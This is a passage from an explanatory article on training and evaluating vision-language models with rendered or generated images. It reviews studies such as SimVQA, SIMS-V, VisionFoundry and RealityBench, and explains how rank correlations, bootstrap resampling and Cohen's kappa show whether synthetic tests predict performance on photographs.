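If the gain is positive, something the model learned from the synthetic images carried over.

The starting model has nearly always been trained on many photographs, so the experiment shows whether a skill practised on synthetic images also works on photographs, a familiar kind of image. The model's score can also rise without any improvement in its visual perception, if it learns what form the answers take or which answers are common.

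### Learning to count from rendered scenes

*SimVQA* (Cascante-Bonilla, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network could learn to count from rendered images. The researchers removed all 48,431 counting questions from VQA v2's training questions about photographs, then trained the network on the remaining 378,018 plus counting questions about rendered scenes.

Some of the renders came from Hypersim, an existing collection of realistic indoor scenes, to which the team added object labels and questions. The team built the rest in ThreeDWorld, a physics simulator with 2,323 objects and 585 materials. A program placed objects in front of a camera, waited 25 frames for them to fall into a natural position and used the simulator's record of each pixel to check how many objects were visible. It then filled in question templates such as "How many chairs are in the bedroom?"

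| Training data | Number questions about photographs | Other questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 without counting questions | 6.1% | 68.9% |
| The same, plus Hypersim | 16.0% | 69.0% |
| The same, plus ThreeDWorld | 21.2% | 68.9% |
| The same, plus both | 25.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy on number questions quadrupled to 25%, and accuracy on the others did not fall. But that is still low compared with the 42.7% scored by a network trained on the real counting questions. Guessing could account for much of the rise. About 85% of the number questions ask for a count, and "2" is such a common answer to those that a model that always gave it would score about 23%. Training a network on the same questions without the images would show how much of the 25% depends on the photographs.

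Rendered images helped little when the training data already included the real counting questions. Hypersim raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.1 points, depending on how the network processed images, and ThreeDWorld changed it by −0.6 to +0.1 points.

Adding yes/no questions about the ThreeDWorld scenes to the training raised accuracy on number questions from 21.2% to 25.4%, and adding colour questions raised it to 27.0%. The team's explanation is that a network has to recognise objects before it can count them.

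#### Feature swapping

To help the network treat real and rendered objects alike, Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues mixed the two inside single training examples. The network did not receive raw pixels. An object detector first turned each image into a list of regions, each with a predicted label and a feature vector (a list of numbers that describes its appearance). Feature swapping works on these lists:

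1. Run the detector on every photograph and render.
2. For each dataset, build a dictionary that lists all the feature vectors found under each label, such as "chair".
3. When a photograph comes up in training, find the regions whose labels also occur in the dictionaries for the renders.
4. Replace the features of a random 20% of the photograph's regions with those of rendered objects that have the same label.
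5. Train on the photograph's original question and answer.

With this method, a photograph of a kitchen might contain one rendered chair among its real ones. The method needs no extra training and doesn't have to make renders look realistic. The table compares it with other ways of bringing rendered and real images together, all using Hypersim and no real counting questions.

| Method | Number questions | Other questions |
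|---|---|---|
| Add the renders and do nothing else | 16.0% | 69.0% |
| Train features that hide which domain an image came from | 16.1% | 66.0% |
| Pull the two distributions of features together | 24.8% | 67.1% |
| Keep separate outputs for real and synthetic answers | 22.9% | 68.7% |
| Feature swapping | 23.4% | 69.1% |

Feature swapping was the only method that improved counting without lowering accuracy on other questions, though it was not the best at counting. With ThreeDWorld, it raised accuracy on number questions from 21.2% to 26.8%. After the team put back 10% of the real counting questions, feature swapping still added 4.0 points with Hypersim but only 0.1 with ThreeDWorld.

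A swap can make the stored answer wrong, such as by putting a white chair where the question asks about a brown one. At 20% this did no visible harm. Most current VLMs divide an image into patches and have no list of labelled objects, so the method does not apply to them directly.

### Rendered people and written captions

*Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data* (Cascante-Bonilla, Shehada and colleagues, 2023) used the same simulator to train CLIP, which is good at recognising objects but weak on relations and attributes. The dataset, SyViC, has 767,738 rendered images, many of which include moving human figures. A program wrote the captions from the simulator's records ("The human is to the right of the backpack").

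After training on SyViC, CLIP did better on two tests that use photographs. Its score rose from 65.5% to 69.9% on VL-Checklist, where the wrong caption differs from the right one by a word, and from 57.2% to 67.1% on ARO, which tests attributes, relations and word order. Its average on 21 ordinary recognition tasks fell by 0.8 points. Two of ARO's four parts offer shuffled versions of the true caption as wrong answers. A model could score higher on those parts by learning to prefer well-formed sentences, without using the image.

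The team also varied the renders. CLIP reached 69.9% on VL-Checklist when the program randomised the size and material of objects, but only 66.3% when it randomised colour as well, perhaps because unnatural colours taught the model false associations. Random colours keep a test such as CLEVR fair, but they seem to make poor training data for a model tested on photographs. Restyling the renders to resemble frames from real videos raised the ARO score from 64.3% to 67.1%, so the look of the original renders had lowered accuracy somewhat.

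### Practising on simulated homes

Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SIMS-V*, trained LLaVA-Video-7B on videos of simulated homes and tested it on VSI-Bench's videos of real rooms. A program built 1,261 indoor scenes and filmed them by moving a camera from room to room and turning it full circle in the middle of each room. It also wrote 203,048 questions from the simulator's records.

#### Why the questions match the test

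The training questions copy the format and structure of those in VSI-Bench, so the main difference between training and test is that the training videos are rendered and the test videos are real. If the wording had changed too, a poor result might have been due only to unfamiliar phrasing.

A drawback of matching is that the model also practices the test's format and may learn which answers are common. When the same model trained on VSI-style questions about other real rooms, its score rose almost as much without the video as with it. A gain on VSI-Bench therefore has to be compared with what a model could score without the video. The last column of the table shows the score for always giving the most frequent answer. The 25,000 training examples covered only the first three types of question.

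| Question asks for | Before training | After training | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which objects appear (trained) | 31.9 | 58.3 | 25.2 |
| Distance between two objects (trained) | 15.2 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Direction of an object (trained) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| Closest object | 44.1 | 53.8 | 25.1 |
| Size of the room | 24.1 | 38.1 | 33.1 |
| Route | 33.5 | 35.1 | 28.4 |
| Number of objects | 49.7 | 46.5 | 62.1 |
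| Size of an object | 46.9 | 41.2 | 29.9 |
| **Average** | **36.0** | **44.4** | **34.0** |

The gain on questions about order of appearance is the best evidence that a visual skill carried over. The score rose by 26.4 points, to more than twice the guessing rate, and by 26.1 points on the debiased version of VSI-Bench. The 20-point gain on distances is less convincing. The model started far below the score it would get by always giving the same answer and ended about three points above it, so it may mainly have learned what range of distances is plausible.

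Over all eight types, the score on the debiased version rose from 30.7 to 38.4. Brown and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model learned to reason visually, but the evidence is weaker than that, because training the same model on questions about real rooms also raised its blind score (without the video) on the debiased version. Blind scores for the model trained on simulated homes would show whether its gain depends on seeing the video.

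#### What got worse

The model's score on estimating object size fell by 5.7 points. The training examples contained no size questions. The team attributes some losses on other tests to forgetting, since it trained the model only on simulated data, and forgetting could explain this loss too. The score fell by only 2.4 points on the debiased version of the test, where knowing the usual size of an object such as a dishwasher helps less.

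Counting accuracy fell most when the team trained on counting directly. Training only on 5,000 simulated counting questions lowered accuracy on real ones by 22.4 points if the training questions asked for a number, and by 5.2 points if they offered answer options. The simulated and real questions were worded the same way, so wording cannot explain the loss. Brown and colleagues suggest that the simulated questions involve a wider variety of objects. The spread of answers may also matter. The right count on VSI-Bench is usually 2, and a model that has learned a different spread from simulated homes may guess 2 less often. In SimVQA, training on renders improved counting, but that network could not count beforehand.

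#### Why three question types beat a copy of the test

The team compared two sets of training questions. The first copied the mix of question types in VSI-Bench, except for route planning, and the second had only questions about distance, direction and order of appearance. The second set did better at every size from 1,000 to 25,000 examples, and had already reached 42.5 with 5,000.

Experiments that trained on one question type at a time suggest the reason. Training on order alone raised the order score by up to 28.9 points. Training on distance raised the distance score and also raised the room size score by 12.2 points, but training on counting hurt performance. A training set that copies the test uses many of its examples on types that help little or make the model worse. The three chosen types also require different information: measurements, the observer's viewpoint, and events over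 time.

The comparison favours the smaller mixture, because the team picked its three types after seeing how each one affected VSI-Bench scores. About three-quarters of the final gain came from the three types in the training data. On other tests, gains varied by model. LLaVA-Video gained 8.6 points on OpenEQA, which asks questions about surroundings, and 4.5 on a test with high-resolution real images. LLaVA-OneVision, a similar model less specialised for video, gained 0.1 and 1.1 points on the same tests.

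#### Simulated or real video?

*Cambrian-S* (2025) compares three sources of training data for the same kind of question, all of which improved the model. Real videos with 3D annotations helped most, followed by simulated videos, then still images with automatically estimated annotations.

*FlowBench* (2026) trains VLMs on videos of a simulator's rooms and tests them on real videos of objects on tabletops, with different wording and even different categories of question. The VLMs still gained 16.9 to 25.0 points on the real test. Practice with the test's phrasing is unlikely to explain the gain, but with so many changes at once, the result cannot show how much performance was lost in moving from simulated to real video.

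### Generated pictures and photographs with the same questions

*VisionFoundry* compares generated images and photographs as training material. Its pipeline starts from the name of a skill, such as depth order. GPT-5.2 writes a question, an answer and a detailed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image draws the picture, and Gemini 3 Pro checks that the picture fits the answer. People checked one run by hand and found that 31 of 140 pictures were wrong, one of which Gemini 3 Pro had accepted.

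Training on 10,000 such examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 66.0% to 76.5% on the 3D part of CV-Bench and from 65.0% to 66.9% on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding in real scenes. MiMo-VL-7B, another open model, went from 50.5% to 81.6% on the general test MMBench and from 39.1% to 52.4% on a test of mathematics with pictures. *VisionFoundry* attributes these gains to better perception, but ten thousand questions about things like depth and direction are unlikely to teach mathematics. The model may instead have learned to answer in the expected format.

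A stricter experiment keeps the questions the same:

1. Take photographs from an existing training set and have Gemini 3 Pro write a caption for each.
2. Have a language model write a question and answer from each caption.
3. Have an image generator draw a new picture from the same caption.
4. Train one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the photographs and another on the generated pictures, with the same questions and answers.

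The table shows how far ahead the copy trained on generated pictures was. The first column comes from a looser version of the experiment, which used 1,000 examples of each kind and had separate questions for the generated pictures.

| Test | Different questions | Identical questions |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench, 2D part | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| CV-Bench, 3D part | +5.3 | +2.6 |
| RealWorldQA | +0.9 | +0.8 |
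| BLINK | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| MMMU | +0.8 | – |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a computer screen) | – | +0.7 |

Because the questions are identical, the differences can't come from their wording or the balance of their answers. On the 3D part of CV-Bench, the advantage halved when the questions matched, so about half of it probably came from better questions. The strict version also shows that training on generated pictures was no handicap.

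The generated images may have done better than the photographs because their stored answers were correct more often, so the result does not show that generated images are better in general. The questions come from captions, and a caption can be wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro describes a dog as facing left when it faces right, the stored answer is wrong for the photograph but correct for the generated image, because the generator will draw the dog facing left. Questions written by people who had looked at the photographs would test this explanation.

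Most of the differences are also small. *VisionFoundry* trained ten copies of the same model on 1,000 generated examples each, one copy per skill. The copies' scores varied by up to 1.3 points on the 2D part of CV-Bench, 2.5 on the 3D part, 1.0 on RealWorldQA, 1.0 on BLINK and 2.0 on ScreenSpot-Pro. Only the 2.1-point difference on BLINK is clearly larger than the variation from choosing a different skill. The strict experiment used one small model that had already learned from many photographs, so it cannot show how a VLM would perform if all its training images were generated.

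### Is there a ceiling for purely synthetic training?

Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, tested that harder case with image classifiers. They trained the classifiers from scratch to recognise ten kinds of object in renders, each showing a 3D model with a random texture, light and viewpoint on a random background. They then tested the classifiers on new renders and on photographs. The table gives results for one standard network, ResNet-50.

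| Training | New renders | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 renders, used repeatedly | 87.6% | 23.4% |
| 12.8 million renders, each used once | 98.2% | 25.0% |
| The same number, with strong random cropping and colour changes | 96.3% | 42.8% |

As Tang and Jia repeatedly doubled the number of training renders, accuracy on new renders approached 100%, but accuracy on photographs levelled off. Guessing would score about 10%. A bigger network did not remove the limit. They conclude that adding more images of the same kind eventually stops helping, and that further improvement requires either more realistic renders or methods that adapt the model to photographs.

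The ceiling applied to renders used alone. Models trained first on 120,000 renders and then on another set of renders scored 47.7% on photographs. Starting with 25,686 photographs instead led to 42.7%, and starting with both led to 49.6%. With much longer training, 12.8 million renders did about as well as ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs (55.0%, compared with 53.8% to 57.1%).

Training on better-looking generated images has not improved results on photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 images of 200 kinds of object with each of thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They trained classifiers on the generated images alone and tested them on photographs. When the prompts gave only the name of the object, accuracy fell as the generators got newer. The team also trained systems to locate objects, which reached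 an average precision of 20.2 after training on photographs, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

The newer generators follow prompts more closely but produce less varied images, and their fine textures differ from those in photographs. Classifiers given only estimated depth, without texture, lost less accuracy. Detailed captions of real photographs made the images more varied and improved the results, but anyone who has those photographs could train on them directly.

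Classifiers trained on photographs recognised the generated images fairly easily, but classifiers trained on generated images did badly on photographs. So a model's good score on synthetic images does not show that those images would make good training data.

These results are compatible with VisionFoundry's. A version of Qwen-Image, the generator behind the 3.1 figure, also worked in its pipeline, where 1,000 examples raised the score on the 3D part of CV-Bench by 7.9 points. The prompts there were detailed and varied, and the VLM had already learned what objects look like in photographs. It needed training in a narrow skill, whereas a classifier trained from scratch has to learn everything about the objects from the generated pictures. *SIMIT* (2026) also trained an existing VLM, using examples the VLM had generated itself, and in some domains these worked better than similar real examples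 with human annotations.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, explain why a large quantity of synthetic data is no guarantee. They assume that the right answer for a given image is the same in both domains. Suppose that no kind of image is more than M times as common among photographs as among the synthetic images. Then

error on photographs ≤ M × error on synthetic images

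With M = 4 and an error of 2% on synthetic images, the error on photographs is at most 8%. This guarantee no longer holds if some photographs resemble nothing the generator produces. Training never penalises mistakes on those photographs, so a flexible enough model can get all of them wrong while being almost perfect on synthetic images, even with unlimited training data.

Odunlami and colleagues showed that a classifier can do well on generated images and still fail on photographs. Using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs, they deliberately built a classifier with an error of at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. Among networks that they trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on photographs too. They recommend using very large numbers of synthetic images and checking the trained model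 rigorously on real ones.

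## Do tests on generated images rank models as photographs do?

A developer choosing a model to read tape measures can use a synthetic test on which every model does badly, as long as the model that does best on it also does best on photographs. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) requires synthetic face recognition tests, at a minimum, to rank models in the same order as tests on real data do, though the scores may differ.

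Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of n models. It is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The table shows four invented models and three invented tests made of rendered images.

| Model | Photographs | Renders, test 1 | Renders, test 2 | Renders, test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
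| B | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 50% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| **ρ with photographs** | – | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In test 1, every model loses 20 points and keeps its rank, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. In test 2, A and B swap places, so each has a d of 1, Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In test 3, C and D swap places instead, which gives the same ρ.

The average gap is +20 in all three tests, but the consequences differ. A developer who relied on test 2 would pick model B and lose ten points of accuracy on photographs. With test 3, the same developer would pick model A and lose nothing. It therefore helps to report a second number beside ρ:

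cost of the choice = best score on photographs − photograph score of the model that won the synthetic test

### Renders of physical work

RealityBench has eleven environments built in Blender, seven from rooftop solar installation and four from vehicle repair. Perrault and colleagues tested 26 models on the renders, but they had comparable photographs for only three of the questions. These asked models to read a tape measure, name the side of a car shown in a picture, and judge whether damage to a car is minor, moderate or severe. They ran 22 of the models on those photographs, and the averages in the table come from the published scores of those 22.

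| | Tape measure | Side of the car | Severity of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on photographs | 17.8% | 82.4% | 52.5% |
| Average on renders | 11.9% | 81.6% | 57.5% |
| Gap | +5.9 | +0.8 | −5.0 |
| ρ | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Best on renders | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Their scores on photographs | 35% and 33% | 96% and 92% | 59% and 59% |
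| Best on photographs | GPT-6 Astra, 44% | Claude Opus 5.5, 96% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 69% |

The question about the tape measure was the hardest of the three on both generated images and photographs, followed by the one about the severity of damage. The gap between scores on the two kinds of image is positive for one question, close to zero for another and negative for the third, but the ranking of models on generated images matches their ranking on photographs about equally well for all three. So the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether a test ranks models correctly.

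Even with a ρ of 0.68, the renders could lead to a poor choice of model. Anyone who picked a tape-reading model from the renders would have been 9 to 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on photographs. On damage, the loss was 10 points. Some of this may be chance, because the 95% intervals for GPT-6 Astra's 44% (34% to 53%) and Claude Opus 5.5's 35% (26% to 47%) overlap.

The renders ranked the weaker tape readers badly. Among the 14 of 22 models that scored 12% or less on the renders, ρ is only about 0.3. Four models scored 1% on the renders but between 2% and 13% on the photographs, so the renders were too hard to distinguish between them. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 4% on the renders and 27% on the photographs, where only five models beat it. (Perrault and colleagues left out 54 of its tape replies for hitting a length limit, so its scores are less reliable than the others'.) Among the eight best models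 on the renders, ρ is 0.67, almost the same as for all 22.

The photographs have limits of their own:

- The three questions come from three of the eleven environments, so there is no evidence about the other eight, or about the benchmark's other task of judging whether a photograph is good enough to prove that work was done.
- The sets are small. The tape set has 133 readings, but they come from 84 photographs of 35 items. The car set has 117 photographs and the damage set has 59. The render scores for the car question move in steps of about four points, which implies that they rest on only about 23 images.
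- One author labelled the sides of the cars and the severity of the damage. The severity ratings date from after the model runs, although the author did not see the models' answers while making them.
- The pictures share a question but not a scene. The tape photographs show everyday objects, not solar panels on a roof.
- The scoring of the car question differs slightly. On photographs, a model got credit for naming any side that was visible.

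*Task Me Anything* (2024), a system that generates tests from photographs and synthetic images, had already made a similar comparison. Models' rankings on photographs had a correlation of 0.85 with their rankings on flat synthetic images and 0.79 with their rankings on 3D renders. The correlation between rankings on the two kinds of synthetic image was 0.99. A developer therefore can't validate one synthetic test by checking it against another, because the two can agree almost perfectly with each other and less well with photographs. In a much smaller comparison, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* found the same order of models on photographs and generated street scenes.

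### Simulated and real videos

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with videos in *SYNCR*, a test of 4,000 multiple-choice questions, each about two to four simulated videos. One task is to put four shuffled clips of colliding objects in order, and another is to count the distinct objects seen on three walks through a building. The team ranked 17 open models by their average SYNCR score and by their scores on two tasks from MVU-Eval, which uses real footage. The rank correlation was 0.86 for the temporal reasoning task and 0.92 for the task of comparing videos.

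The models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on most tests, so size alone could produce some of this agreement. A partial correlation removes that part:

ρ(x, y given z) = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √((1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²))

Here x is the score on SYNCR, y is the score on real videos and z is the size of the model. For temporal reasoning, the published scores give correlations of 0.596 between SYNCR and size and 0.579 between the real task and size:

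(0.855 − 0.596 × 0.579) / √((1 − 0.596²)(1 − 0.579²)) ≈ 0.78

The corresponding figure for comparing videos is 0.87, so size explains only a small part of the agreement.

Ghazanfari and colleagues warn that a general ability to understand video could still produce these correlations, which therefore don't show that SYNCR isolates the skill of combining several videos. Model size is only a rough stand-in for general video ability. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, one of the two largest models in the group, scored 25.2% on SYNCR, which is close to guessing. A stricter control would replace z with each model's score on an unrelated video test.

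If general ability drives both the synthetic and the real scores, a developer can use SYNCR to pick the better of two models that differ a lot in general ability. It will help much less with two models that are about equally good overall and differ only in the skill the developer needs, because the two rankings may then disagree.

#### How much the spread of models matters

A high rank correlation is easier to achieve when the models differ widely. The models in Ghazanfari and colleagues' study range from one that answered 14% of the temporal questions about real videos correctly to two that answered 70.5% correctly, and almost any video test would separate those. Among the eight models that scored highest on SYNCR, the correlations calculated from the published scores are only about 0.37 with temporal reasoning and 0.48 with comparison. Correlations from eight models are very imprecise,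 but the narrower group is more relevant because a developer usually has to choose among models of similar ability.

InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are about the same size. InternVL3.5-38B scores six percentage points higher on SYNCR (34.3% against 28.3%) but nine points lower on temporal reasoning about real videos (55.0% against 64.0%).

SYNCR is also too hard for the weakest models in the group. Five of the 17 score within 1.5 points of the 24.4% that guessing would average, so their order on SYNCR is mostly noise. On the real comparison task, the same five range from 1.5% to 56.3%. The correlations don't include any closed models, the best of which, GPT-6 Astra, scored 64.5% on SYNCR, compared with 37.5% for the best open model.

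### Rebuilding rendered chess boards

To see whether their renders were realistic enough, Arnould and colleagues rebuilt 80 of their rendered chess scenes with a real board and real pieces. There are ten scenes for each number of pieces from one to eight, and the correct count for each physical copy came from the program's record of the render. This is a better match than RealityBench's, because every photograph corresponds to one render.

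Their correlations answer a different question from the ones above, however. They calculated a separate one for each of eight models:

1. Ask the model to count the pieces in every render and every photograph, using six prompts.
2. For each number of pieces, average the results over the ten scenes and six prompts. This gives eight averages for renders and eight for photographs.
3. Correlate the two sets of eight.

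ρ was above 0.99 for six models. It was 0.93 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a small open model, and 0.64 for the 12-billion version.

A high ρ means that the piece counts that were harder in the renders were also harder in the photographs. It does not rank the models or rule out a large gap in accuracy, since a model that was 30 points less accurate on photographs at every piece count would still have a ρ of 1.

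It is also unclear what the correlations measure. Arnould and colleagues say in their main text that they averaged predictions, but in the appendix that they averaged accuracy. If they averaged the predicted counts, a correlation near 1 is easy to reach, because any model that predicts higher counts for fuller boards will have one. If they averaged accuracy, the result is more impressive. Either way, boards with one to eight pieces are the easy end of their task, and most of the errors on their renders came with fuller boards.

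This use of the method can help a developer who has already chosen a model. If the model starts to fail in the same places on renders and photographs, the developer can map its weak points with cheap renders. Developers have to check this match for each model, as the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 shows.

### Drone pictures: one success and one failure

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, asked whether a developer would choose the same model from synthetic drone pictures as from real ones. The choice was the same in one of the two cases they studied and different in the other.

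#### Debris on roads

The synthetic images here were drone photographs that Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, had edited to add debris to the road. A model screened the results for obvious faults, a person reviewed each image, and people drew boxes around the debris. The team compared the resulting 200 images with 76 unedited drone photographs of real debris. Four systems had to find the debris. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B are general VLMs, while LocateAnything-3B and Rex-Omni specialise in locating objects. The systems are scored by F1, which penalises both missed debris and false alarms.

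| System | F1, photographs | F1, synthetic | Gap | False alarms per photograph | False alarms per synthetic image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 | +7.5 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 44.3 | +9.9 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 51.8 | 39.5 | +12.3 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 | +20.5 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

All four models did worse on the synthetic images but kept the same order, so ρ is 1. To find out how much this depended on the particular images, Zhi and colleagues used the bootstrap, resampling the images at random with repeats allowed and recalculating the scores 10,000 times for each kind of image. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first every time on both kinds.

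Using the bootstrap, the team could not establish which of any two of the other three models was better. When they randomly cut the synthetic set to 76 images, again 10,000 times, Gemini stayed first in every subset, but the full order matched the order on the photographs in only 71% of them. One would expect this from the scores, since Gemini led by 20 points on the photographs and less than eight points separated the other three.

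The systems also all raised more false alarms, though they found about as much debris per image as before. Rex-Omni raised more than five times as many false alarms. A developer could use the synthetic test to choose Gemini, but not to estimate how often a drone operator would face a false alarm.

A developer should also be careful when the same company made both the image generator and one of the candidates, as here. On MIMO-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash did far better on crowded scenes generated by another Gemini model than on photographs. Gemini lost the fewest points on the synthetic debris, but it was also the best system on the photographs, so its win doesn't depend on any advantage with generated images.

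#### Vehicles and pedestrians

The failure involved four object detectors, which are trained to find a fixed list of object types and take no text input. The real test used 1,610 drone photographs from the public VisDrone collection, and the synthetic test used 446 generated scenes of fires, illegal parking, street vending and similar events. Both tests measured average precision on the same eight categories, such as cars and pedestrians.

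| Detector | Photographs | Synthetic | Rank on photographs | Rank on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 | 4 | 3 |

The best of the four detectors on photographs came last on the synthetic images, giving a ρ of −0.2. But the four scored so closely on photographs that a developer who chose RF-DETR instead would have lost only 1.3 points of average precision. Zhi and colleagues did not run the bootstrap on this case, so even the order on photographs is uncertain. RealityBench's ρ for tape measures was much higher, at 0.68, yet choosing a model by that test would have lost far more points, though those are points of accuracy, not average precision.

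In a separate check, Zhi and colleagues compared the synthetic scenes with real photographs of the same kinds of event and found that their content differed. People appeared in 81% of the real photographs of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones. The synthetic scenes also lacked small objects. In three of the five kinds of scene, only 0.4% to 1.1% of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. The team does not claim that these differences caused the change in ranking, but a test without small objects cannot be used to determine which detector finds them best.

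#### Counting the cost of wrong orders

Some robotics work reports the size of ranking mistakes as well as ρ. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares simulated tests of robot-control models with real trials, using a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. For each model, this measure finds the largest difference in real score between that model and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all the models. For the four drone detectors, the result is 1.8 points.

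In the robot results for visual changes, one simulator had a ρ of 0.7 and a violation of 0.102. Another had a ρ of 0.6 and a violation of 0.046, so the simulator with the better rank correlation made more serious mistakes. A third had a ρ of zero.

### What a developer needs to check

With few models, a test can match the photographs' ranking by chance. Four models have 24 possible orders, so a test that ranked them at random would reproduce the photographs' order one time in 24 and reach a ρ of 0.8 or more one time in six. For larger groups of n models, ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3), which gives an approximate 95% interval for ρ. For RealityBench's tape question, with 22 models and a ρ of 0.68, the interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.86. With eight models and the same ρ, it would run from about zero to 0.94. A developer who measures a ρ of 0.7 needs about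 23 models to be reasonably sure that the true value is above 0.4. That number is optimistic because the calculation treats the models as independent, and 16 of RealityBench's 22 come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The models used to check a test should have a similar spread of ability to the models the developer would choose among. A correlation over models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters shows that the test can separate good models from bad ones, which the developer could probably do without it. The test also has to be hard enough that the candidates don't all score close to 100%, but not so hard that they all score near chance.

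Few developers have 23 serious candidates, so most should compare pairs of models directly on photographs. If two models disagree in correctness on a share s of n photographs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(s/n). If s is 30%, detecting a nine-point difference takes about 140 photographs, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 460. All three of RealityBench's photograph sets are smaller than that, so they can only distinguish models whose scores are far apart.

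**Agreement on single items.** When every photograph has a synthetic twin, as with the chess boards, a developer can check whether a model gets the same items right on both. This is useful with only two or three candidates, because the evidence comes from the number of images and not from the number of models. The raw share of matching results can mislead. A model that is right on 80% of the renders and 80% of the photographs would get the same result on 68% of the pairs even if the two were unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

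kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

For this model, 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.06, almost no agreement beyond chance, and 90% gives 0.69. Perfect agreement is an unrealistic target because a model does not always give the same answer twice. When Perrault and colleagues ran nine models twice on the same 150 renders with the same prompt, the models changed their answers about whether the work had a defect on 5% to 17% of the renders. Running each image twice shows how much agreement is possible.

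A test that passes these checks is best for narrowing a list of candidate models. In the debris case, the developer could safely have dropped the three systems far behind Gemini. If Gemini had not been a candidate, the developer could not have chosen among the other three using the synthetic images and would have needed more photographs.

The checks also become outdated, because a new model may have trained on images like those in the test, and its rank on them may not predict its rank on photographs. On MIMO-Bench's attribute questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash beat GPT-5 by 23 points on generated images but trailed it by seven on photographs. A developer who had validated that test on older models and then judged Gemini by it alone would have switched to a model that was worse on photographs.
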